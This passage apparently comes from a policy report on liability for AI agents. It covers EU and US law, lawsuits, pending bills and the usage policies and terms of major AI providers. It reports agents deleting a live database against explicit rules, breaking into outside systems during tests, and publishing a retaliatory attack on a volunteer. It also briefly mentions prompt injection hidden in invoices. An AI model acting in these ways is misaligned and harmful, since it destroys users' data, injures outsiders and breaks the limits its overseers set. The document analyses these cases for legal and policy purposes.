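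The comparison can also make the provider liable to outsiders. A US court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. In material on a draft AI AGENT Act, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) says that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary has to put the client's interests first, and since software cannot owe legal duties, that duty would have to fall on the company behind it.

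### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly includes software, and its recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must have the necessary national laws in place by 9 December. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 changed the date to include products launched on the 9th.

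Agents already on sale stay under the old 1985 directive. But a substantial modification, including one the manufacturer delivers as an update, makes a product count as new. A new underlying model could count as such a modification if it changes the agent's performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and also increases the risk.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn, and the likely effect of other products connected to it. Under the recitals, the test is safety, not fitness for use, so an agent is not defective merely because it writes poor letters. The recitals also provide that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour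 causes harm, so arguing that an agent's action was unpredictable does little to protect the provider.

Under European Union law, reasonably foreseeable use includes the use described in the manufacturer's information, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". It also includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's loss of concentration. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. These rules largely follow the division between use and misuse drawn for machinery, including its doubtful treatment of shortcuts that are predictable but unlawful. An owner who approves payments without reading them should fall within foreseeable use.

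**Claimants and losses.** Only natural persons can claim, so a building firm that is a limited company cannot. The directive also limits the types of loss:

| What the agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes | Private data |
| Turns off the heating in the owner's home, and the pipes burst | Yes | Damage to private property |
| Deletes the purchase ledger | No | Data used for professional purposes |
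| Deletes a contact list used for both friends and customers | No | Data used partly for professional purposes |
| Pays €11,000 instead of €1,100 | No | Purely financial loss |
| Sends the wage list to a supplier | No | Privacy breach, which other laws cover |

Claimants must still prove a defect to recover covered losses. Damage to an object used both at home and at work, such as a laptop, is covered, but the loss of data used for both, such as a file on that laptop, is not.

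Under the European rules, claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, they need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can then rebut the presumption. Courts also presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it must disclose, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. In US debates, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proving negligence or a defect an impossible burden when a few laboratories hold the evidence, and the European rules remove part of that burden.

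A model provider can be liable as the manufacturer of a component, and the injured person may claim the whole amount from either the model provider or the agent provider. An outsider's contribution does not reduce either provider's liability. For example, if a fraudster uses prompt injection to exploit a weakness that makes the agent defective, the provider cannot deduct the fraudster's share. The injured person's own fault can reduce or remove the claim.

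A contract cannot limit or exclude liability to the injured person under the directive. The building firm's €9,900 falls outside the directive, so this ban does not protect it.

The EU's rules thus support the argument from advertising but do not cover the losses that office agents are most likely to cause, so businesses have to rely on their contracts and national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability on 11 February 2025, as Law360 notes, and no replacement is expected.

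### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it places above search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users can check the information themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and described the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities.

Agent providers will probably use the same two defences. These would be even weaker for an agent, because a reader can check a summary before acting on it, whereas the invoice agent has already paid. But the case concerned published information, so it is only an indication of how a court might treat an unwanted action. Schneier also leaves open whether the ruling will stand.

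### Misuse and shared fault in American law

American product liability is mainly state law. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, says courts should consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether a manufacturer should have chosen a safer design. It also ranks a safer design above a warning if the design is reasonable and the warning would leave a significant risk. This ranking is close to the three-step method.

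Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence for a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if the jury can regard it as the only cause of the harm. Predictable carelessness can still reduce the injured person's compensation.

American courts are only beginning to apply these rules to AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to go ahead, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Purely financial losses between businesses are again difficult, because many states leave them to contract law.

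California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't itself make anyone liable, and defendants may still dispute foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault. In the €9,900 case, the provider would be unable to blame the agent but could still blame the owner.

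In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI pleaded that misuse and unauthorised or unforeseeable use had contributed to the harm, and cited terms of use that he had allegedly broken. ChatGPT was not acting as an agent, but an agent provider could plead the same defence whenever a customer breaks one of its rules.

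Providers usually prohibit uses they expect some people to attempt, so a prohibition is weak evidence that a use was unforeseeable and may help to prove that it was foreseeable. A provider has a better defence if the user deliberately bypassed a working safeguard, though even that may be predictable. Bexis (2025) noted on a blog for defence lawyers that, as of December 2025, no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot cases.

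**Benavides v. Tesla.** In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a junction and hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her companion. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had oversold what it could do.

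In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

The jury divided fault by percentage between a careless user and a misleading product. That suggests a way to treat an owner who confirms payments without reading them, since that owner contributes to a loss the provider could have prevented. But the percentages from a fatal crash are no guide to how to divide a loss on an invoice, and because of the punitive damages, they did not alone determine the total owed.

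### When an agent attacks another company

The agents that broke into real systems during tests raised a harder problem, because the victims had no contract with anyone involved. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could face liability for an autonomous agent's intrusion under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. That law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if nobody ordered the attack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the law professor Gabriel Weil fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anybody being legally responsible.

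Courts may soon have to decide who bears the loss when an agent's advertised task goes wrong. By late September 2026, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Kovacs also reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Providers thus accept that they may have to pay for such losses, which is a reason to insure against them now.

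The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. Liability can work only if victims have a claim they can win, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt existing law gives them one.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wants to use the powers his agency already has. At an event on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting the habit of treating AI tools like people. He added that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, records later showed that it had followed its instructions. That claim is too broad, since the agent at PocketOS broke explicit rules, but breaking them did not make the software responsible.

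Ferguson's earlier positions fit the argument from advertising well. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews, because he did not think a provider was liable merely for offering a capability that others could misuse. On the same day he supported the case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. As Brinsa stresses, Ferguson's remarks about agents are one official's view, not law.

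Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers of agents that hack, under criminal and civil law | Announced around 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan) | Developers, even if they took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |
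| AI LEAD Act | Developers of defective AI systems, and some deployers | Senate bill from 2025 |

The Hawley-Murphy bill sets different liability tests for operators and developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The developer test resembles foreseeable misuse and would cover cases where nobody intended an attack. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a firm whose agent overpays a supplier.

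Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Holding developers liable even when they took reasonable care answers Hawthorne's worry about outsiders, but it could also make a developer pay for a deployer's recklessness unless the final text divides the loss between them.

The AI LEAD Act comes closest to the division of liability used for machinery. As the Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, the bill would hold developers liable for defective design, missing warnings and broken express warranties. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. They could also ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes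 Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer that used an agent as advertised could therefore usually avoid liability.

Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Time is also short, because any bill this Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

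### PocketOS, party by party

The cloud company Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, so the lasting loss was mainly the disruption, the work of reconstructing bookings, and any business the car rental firms lost.

Cursor, the agent provider, bears the most responsibility under the argument from advertising. It offered the agent for programming and advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they failed to stop one. PocketOS's best claim in the US would probably be for a broken promise or misleading advertising, because a product liability claim for purely financial loss would face the obstacles described above. If California law applied, AB 316 would prevent Cursor from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. Cursor's contract with PocketOS could still limit how much PocketOS recovers.

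Anthropic supplied the model that guessed what the deletion would affect. It can improve the model for all agent providers, but Cursor decided which commands the agent could run without confirmation. Anthropic should therefore bear a smaller share, unless it promised that the model would stay within such limits, or knew of a weakness that it did not disclose to Cursor. If PocketOS bought the model only as part of Cursor's product, it may have no contract with Anthropic.

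Railway did not supply the agent, but it could have prevented the loss most cheaply. It could have restricted each token to one purpose or imposed a waiting period before a live volume is deleted, and either measure would have protected every customer from human mistakes too. Railway had also promoted a connector for AI agents the day before, so it could hardly argue that the danger from such agents was unforeseeable. It has a better defence on the backups, because its documentation disclosed the risk.

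PocketOS would have to answer to the rental firms for the agent it chose to use, as it would for an employee, subject to its contracts with them. If PocketOS brought its own claim against the suppliers, a court that divides fault could reduce its damages because it had stored the token and had no recent copy of the data elsewhere. The reduction for the missing copy should apply only to the extra disruption this caused. The reduction for storing the token should be small because PocketOS did not know that the token could delete data.

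**The rental firms and their customers** had no influence over any of this. The firms' clearest claim is against PocketOS, which may be too small to pay. A law like Trahan's draft might let them sue a developer directly. The new EU directive would not help the firms or their customers even if the same thing happened in Europe in 2027. Companies cannot claim under it, and it does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of a traveller who arrives to find no car.

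## What current usage policies cover and leave out

AI companies spread their written rules for customers over several documents. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the AI. The terms of service are the contract and set out who pays when something goes wrong. A product guide explains how to use a particular agent, and a system card describes how the company tested a model or agent and which safeguards it added. The owner of the building firm accepts the usage policy and the terms by signing up, but may never open the product guide or the system card.

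The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly ban abuse. Where the companies address careless use, they do so mostly in product guides, and they rely heavily on the user to watch the agent. Their contracts leave most of the risk with the user.

### The texts in force

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026 and apply to all its services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024, before most of today's agents went on sale. It still carried that date when ConductAtlas last captured it in October 2026.

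Only Anthropic's policy has a guideline on agents, and it is two sentences long. OpenAI's policy has no section on them, and Google's doesn't mention them. However, Google Cloud, which serves business customers, extends its own acceptable use policy to agents.

Google deals with agents mainly in its product guides. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* covers a personal agent that can work in the background, and *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* covers a feature that operates websites in the user's browser.

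Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025, and Google's US terms (2026) took effect on 30 July 2026. OpenAI's US consumer terms date from 1 January 2026, according to Loyal Agents, a research project that compared four AI companies' consumer terms in April. OpenAI's *Service terms* add rules for people who build and share GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT.

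The sales material includes OpenAI's July 2025 launch announcement for ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's pages on the automatic checker in Claude Code, and *The new Gemini Enterprise*, a blog post by two Google managers (Delahunty and Gerstenhaber, 2026).

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the agent for? | No purpose stated in the policy | No purpose stated; products "may not be suitable for all use cases" | A few example tasks, and "many more tasks" |
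| How does the company deal with careless use? | "Human review" of high-stakes actions | Review by a "qualified person" in listed areas; independent limits for physical equipment | Confirmation prompts and other safeguards, but above all "active supervision" |
| Which abuses does it ban, and how does it enforce the ban? | Fraud, weapons, hacking and others; monitoring and loss of access | Much the same list; blocked outputs, warnings, suspension | Much the same list; automated and human checks, suspension |
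| Who is responsible for what the agent does? | Builders of GPTs are "solely responsible" for their configurations | The user, for "all Actions" | "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task" |
| Does this agree with the advertising? | Largely | Poorly, on unattended work | Poorly, on unattended work |

### What the agents are for

Both Google guides describe safeguards that help Gemini decline requests "outside of its intended purpose", but neither defines that purpose. The examples for Spark include archiving newsletters and compiling a news digest. Those for auto browse include booking hotels, ordering food, "online finance chores like fetching receipts" and other administrative tasks. The owner of the building firm could reasonably conclude that paying a supplier counts as an administrative task, or that Google meant only fetching receipts.

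Google can write a clearer statement when an agent serves a single field. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* include an "Intended Use" clause for Co-Scientist, an agent that proposes research ideas. The clause describes the agent as a supplement to scientific research rather than a replacement, and its outputs as suggestions for general experimental approaches. A laboratory that ran a dangerous experiment directly from the agent's output would clearly be outside the intended use.

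A similar clause is harder to write for an agent that handles email, shopping and travel, but Google could at least list the kinds of task it has tested Spark on. In the EU, the Commission's draft guidelines would count against a provider that leaves the purpose this open. The guidelines do not affect Spark yet, because Google does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

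OpenAI and Anthropic have a better reason for not stating a purpose in their usage policies. Each company's policy covers a chatbot, a coding agent and thousands of products that other companies build on its models, so no single purpose would fit them all. The natural place to state an agent's purpose is in its own documentation.

### Supervising an agent that works in the background

In the Spark guide, Google warns users against several predictable kinds of carelessness. It tells them not to type passwords or payment details into a task, to avoid scheduling sensitive tasks, and to read confirmation requests closely.

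Google backs some of these warnings with safeguards. Gemini may hand the browser to the user when a website needs a password, so the user has less reason to type it into the task. Gemini asks for confirmation before it sends messages, makes purchases or changes data, and it only browses websites relevant to the task. In auto browse, Google may also have the user take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. If this works reliably, a user who clicks through every prompt still has to make the payment personally.

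Google calls the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk" when using Spark. This reverses the order of the three-step method for machinery, in which relying on the user comes last.

Spark is especially hard to supervise. Its scheduled tasks run automatically in the background, and Google warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action. A user can have 15 tasks running at once. Auto browse allows up to 200 requests a day on the most expensive plan, and watching all 200 for one minute each would take three hours and twenty minutes. These limits restrict computing use, and customers who pay more get more tasks to supervise.

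Users can also easily make a mistake when stopping the agent. If a user clicks "Stop" in the Chrome side panel while Spark is browsing, Gemini may continue the task in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click a different "Stop" in the Spark text box. Someone who sees the agent ordering the wrong goods will predictably click the nearest button. A machine designer would treat this as a fault in the emergency stop. The simple fix is to make either button stop the whole task, and a separate button could offer to continue it by other means.

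### Independent limits for robots but not for bank accounts

Anthropic comes closest to machinery safety where its models control physical equipment. If a robot arm or a vehicle that could injure someone acts on a model's output without human approval, the customer must meet several conditions:

- A qualified person can observe the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment stops or holds a safe state when that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails.
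- Any limits needed for safety, such as speed, force or operating area, are enforced by the equipment or by a controller that does not depend on the model.

The last condition means a wrong decision by the model cannot raise the arm's speed above its limit. The customer must build this safeguard, and a warning to the operator is not enough.

Anthropic has no such rule for agents that work with accounts and data. Under its policy, an invoice agent's payment limit can exist only in its written instructions, and a coding agent that has been told not to delete a live database can still have the access to do so. At PocketOS, the rules against destructive commands were also only instructions, and they failed.

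The difference exists because Anthropic wrote its high-risk rules to protect individuals, and a robot arm can kill someone, while a wrong payment usually costs a company money. But the same engineering argument applies to both, and a one-sentence rule for accounts could require a system that does not depend on the model to enforce limits on payments, deletions and recipients.

### Human review of high-stakes decisions

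Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all restrict what AI may do without a person in sensitive areas such as employment, but their rules differ in strictness. Google bans automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact" on a person's rights if no human supervises them. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes transactions and submissions, as well as decisions, without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendation to review it "meaningfully", and requires that the person affected be told AI was involved.

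Suppose the owner of the building firm asks an agent to pick the best five of forty job applications, then reads those five and invites the applicants. Screening and rejecting candidates are on Anthropic's list, so the owner should also review the thirty-five rejections and tell the applicants about the AI. OpenAI does not specify what the review must include, and Google's term "supervision" is even looser, so the owner might think that reading five applications is enough under either policy.

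Each company therefore allows recruitment under certain conditions. The Commission's draft guidelines treat usage policies as evidence of what a provider intends, so this permission makes it harder for a company to argue that recruitment is outside the intended use of an agent that the company itself sells.

None of the policies addresses a reviewer who approves everything. Anthropic's wording is better than the others because it excludes reviews in name only, but the company cannot see whether an owner has read an application. An agent provider could do more through design, for example by showing the reason for each rejection and requiring the owner to open an application before rejecting it.

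The policies also lead to different results for the agent's main job, which is paying suppliers:

- **OpenAI** includes "financial activities and credit" among the sensitive areas. An €800 payment for timber probably doesn't materially affect anyone's interests, but a payment of €60,000 for a roof might, and would then need human review.
- **Anthropic** exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual, as well as carrying out a decision that a person has already made. Paying a supplier company therefore needs no review under these rules, however large the sum.
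- **Google** may have the user complete the payment when the agent is working through auto browse. The amount makes no difference.

If the same owner asks for help with a personal tax return, Anthropic treats the request as high-risk and requires someone with the training or experience to check the result. It does not require anyone to review a €60,000 payment that an agent sends to a stranger, so its rules protect individuals from bad advice much better than they protect small firms from bad payments.

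### Banning and policing abuse

The usage policies cover abuse most thoroughly. All three ban hacking, weapons, the sexual exploitation of children, and fraud such as the false repair bills described earlier. Anthropic also lists specific abuses, such as fake reviews and networks of websites designed to mislead search engines, and exempts security testing that the system's owner has authorised.

The companies enforce their usage policies. OpenAI monitors use and can withdraw access, with a right of appeal. Anthropic can warn customers, slow or suspend their access, or close their accounts, and its products block some outputs immediately. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes a combination of automated systems and human review.

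For material or repeated breaches, Google may delete the customer's whole Google Account, so a small firm that keeps its email and documents there could lose them along with its agent. Google gives notice where reasonably possible and allows appeals, which matters because fraud-detection software will sometimes flag honest customers.

A usage policy gives little protection against outsiders. Anthropic and Google both forbid their users to attempt prompt injection, but a criminal who hides instructions in an invoice may have no account with either company. Only safeguards in the agent can stop this attack. Google explains prompt injection clearly in its guides and says that restricting the agent to relevant websites is one protection. But the sentence that makes users responsible for Gemini's actions has no exception for an agent that an outsider has taken over.

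Some bans may also discourage useful testing. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, but it permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". An independent engineer who wanted to test how easily ordinary users could misuse an agent would therefore have trouble telling whether the test was allowed. OpenAI has good reason to stop criminals from presenting an attack as research, but it could exempt tests that people run on their own accounts and data.

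### When the agent breaks the policy

Usage policies developed around chatbots. If a person asks a chatbot for a fraudulent letter, the request itself breaks the rules. An agent can break them without any such request. Anthropic's policy has two sentences on agents, which address this by making users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy follow the policy, including when those agents act through browsers and connected systems.

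An agent described earlier published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its change to a software library. Anthropic's usage policy bans harassment. If such an agent ran on Claude, the person who started it would be responsible under the policy, even if that person had asked only for a software fix, and even though Anthropic trained the model that retaliated.

Anthropic can defend the rule because it doesn't choose the task or tools of an agent that another company builds, and because customers who could blame the software would have little reason to supervise it. This defence is weaker when Anthropic sells the whole agent. The rule also treats an owner who orders an agent to harass someone the same as one whose agent does so during an ordinary task, although the first case is abuse and the second is a failure in intended use. A fair policy would let Anthropic stop the agent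 in both cases but penalise only owners who gave the order or ignored clear signs of trouble.

Many agents come from companies such as Cursor and Replit, which build on other companies' models. Anthropic's policy treats these companies as users, so they answer to Anthropic for what their agents do. OpenAI similarly makes the builder of a GPT solely responsible for its content and configuration, and for output based on them. Responsibility thus passes from the model provider to the agent provider, which can use its own contract to pass it on to the customer. But *Loyal Agents* points out that an agent provider can instead accept duties towards its customers, even if the model provider accepts none.

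### What the contracts leave to the user

*Loyal Agents* finds that the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all shift risk to the user without accepting any duty of loyalty, and that paying for a subscription makes no real difference. OpenAI's contract for business customers goes further, stating that the two sides are "not legal partners or agents".

Under Anthropic's terms, individual users are responsible for all actions Claude takes for them and use it at their own risk. Anthropic excludes liability for every kind of damage as far as the law allows, even if the damage was foreseeable, and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the last six months' fees. Google caps its liability at the greater of $200 or twelve months' fees, but does not limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

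For a customer who pays $20 a month, the liability cap is $120 at Anthropic and $240 at Google. Both are far below the €9,900 that the building firm lost when the agent misread an invoice. The law may override these caps, but a customer has to go to court to test this.

The companies also differ on who pays when other people bring claims against them. Google asks only business customers to cover its costs, and only if the customer used the service unlawfully or broke the terms. Anthropic asks individual users to cover claims that arise from any use of the service or its actions. Read literally, Anthropic's terms could leave a user with its legal bill if a supplier sued Anthropic over a payment that Claude had sent to a stranger, even if the user had followed every instruction.

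Anthropic's index of its published documents shows that the terms depend on the subscription, so consumer terms can apply to a business, which the owner might not expect. Individual plans come under the consumer terms, even for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Team and enterprise plans come under the commercial terms. For business customers who try test features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to $1,000 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is less, and caution that such features "may not be suitable for production use".

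Google Cloud's December 2025 additional terms for the business edition of *Gemini Enterprise* make the customer "solely responsible" for configuring the agents, authorising their access and supervising them, and for everything they do. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* repeats the sentence from the auto browse guide that makes the user responsible, including for unexpected purchases.

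### Advertising work that nobody watches

These conditions do not match how the companies sell agents. In its consumer terms, Anthropic tells users not to rely on any action an agent takes "without independently confirming" its accuracy, but its advertising features a customer who left an agent working overnight.

An owner who starts the agent in the evening and checks its work the next morning satisfies the terms if the agent only writes drafts. If it sends payments, the check comes too late to stop them, and confirming each one beforehand would remove most of the advertised benefit.

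For business customers, Delahunty and Gerstenhaber describe Gemini Enterprise as built for agents that "execute complex, multi-step work processes". The customer remains solely responsible for supervising them. This division of responsibility is reasonable if Google provides the means to supervise, such as logs, spending limits and narrow permissions. But customers who are promised that agents will take over complex work are less likely to supervise them closely, because checking every step can take as long as doing the work.

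OpenAI's advertising for ChatGPT agent was more consistent with the company's rules. At the launch in July 2025, OpenAI suggested tasks such as planning a breakfast and buying the ingredients. But it also said the agent would ask permission before a purchase, require the user to watch during certain critical tasks such as sending email, and refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

Advertisements can't list every condition, and customers know this. But a condition that removes the main benefit advertised is a problem. A company that advertises an agent for unattended work should make it safe to run unattended or state next to the claim which tasks still need a person.

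### Legal advice and Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A lawsuit from March 2026 shows how far people's use of a product can depart from its usage policy. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over the conduct of a woman who had settled a disability claim with the insurer. According to the complaint, she showed ChatGPT an email from her lawyer, later dismissed the lawyer, and used ChatGPT to write dozens of court filings to try to reopen the dispute. At least one filing cited a case that did not exist.

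Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and abusing the court process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI responded that the complaint had no merit. ChatGPT wrote the documents but did not file them, so it was working as a chatbot, not an agent. An agent with access to the court's electronic filing system could have written and filed them.

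OpenAI has changed its rule on legal advice since the events in the complaint began. The October 2025 version, as quoted by the legal blog Practice Source, prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Practice Source reports that many saw this as an attempt to reduce OpenAI's legal risk. Read broadly, the rule covered anyone who asked ChatGPT what to do about a lawsuit.

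The current policy bans "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice. It is aimed at a company that sells an AI lawyer, and a person who asks ChatGPT about her own dispute no longer seems to break it. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not mention this change separately but refers to clearer requirements for high-stakes uses.

The narrower rule is more honest, because people who can't afford a lawyer will predictably ask a chatbot, and many of them get useful help. A ban that OpenAI knew its customers would ignore might have protected the company, but nobody else. But the new wording makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a customer who asks for legal help has misused the product.

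The rule on high-stakes actions requires human review of legal submissions, but someone who files her own motions satisfies it by reading them first, even if she cannot tell that a cited case is invented. Anthropic requires a qualified person to check legal documents before an individual signs or files them. Taken literally, this would prevent people without a lawyer from using Claude to draft a claim, and Anthropic's listed exceptions do not include people who ask on their own behalf. Google tells users not to rely on its services for legal advice.

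If legal self-help is a predictable use, the machinery method calls for a design measure before a warning. A provider could check every cited case against a legal database and mark those it cannot find. This would have caught the invented citation in the complaint, but it would not have flagged a long series of hopeless motions with accurate citations. The woman decided to file those motions, and judges can restrict people who abuse the courts. But Nippon never accepted OpenAI's terms and could not prevent the filings, whatever share of responsibility she bears.

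### Limits of use in guides and system cards

A company can fairly object that a usage policy exists to stop abuse, and that an AI agent's limits belong in its product guide and system card. A crane rental contract, for example, need not explain how to lift a load, because the manual does. On this view, a policy that omits the agent's limits is not defective.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI describe agent risks and safeguards in documents other than their usage policies. Google's guides list risks that its prohibited use policy doesn't mention, including wrong quantities in a shopping basket and tasks that the agent wrongly reports as finished. Anthropic describes Claude Code's permission rules, sandbox and automatic checker in its product documents and has published the checker's error rates. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent describes confirmations, supervision and refusals, which the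 company's general usage policy doesn't cover in detail. Judging these companies by their usage policies alone would greatly understate their safety work.

But documents of this quality are uncommon. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al., February 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Companies published much more about their agents' capabilities than about their safety.

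The survey covers only what companies disclose, so an agent with no published tests may still have passed many. It also describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, and some will have changed. Even so, customers can't tell which tasks an unpublished test covered. A system card for the underlying model doesn't solve this, because the agent provider adds tools, permissions and instructions that the model provider may never have tested together.

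The better guides also leave out much of what a statement of limits would contain. For Spark, Google gives example tasks, lists the connected services and explains which actions need confirmation, but it does not tell customers how often the agent makes a wrong purchase, how long it can safely run alone, or which tests a new model must pass before it takes over existing schedules. The guide advises care with anything "where a mistake could be a problem", which leaves the owner of the building firm to work out those limits alone.
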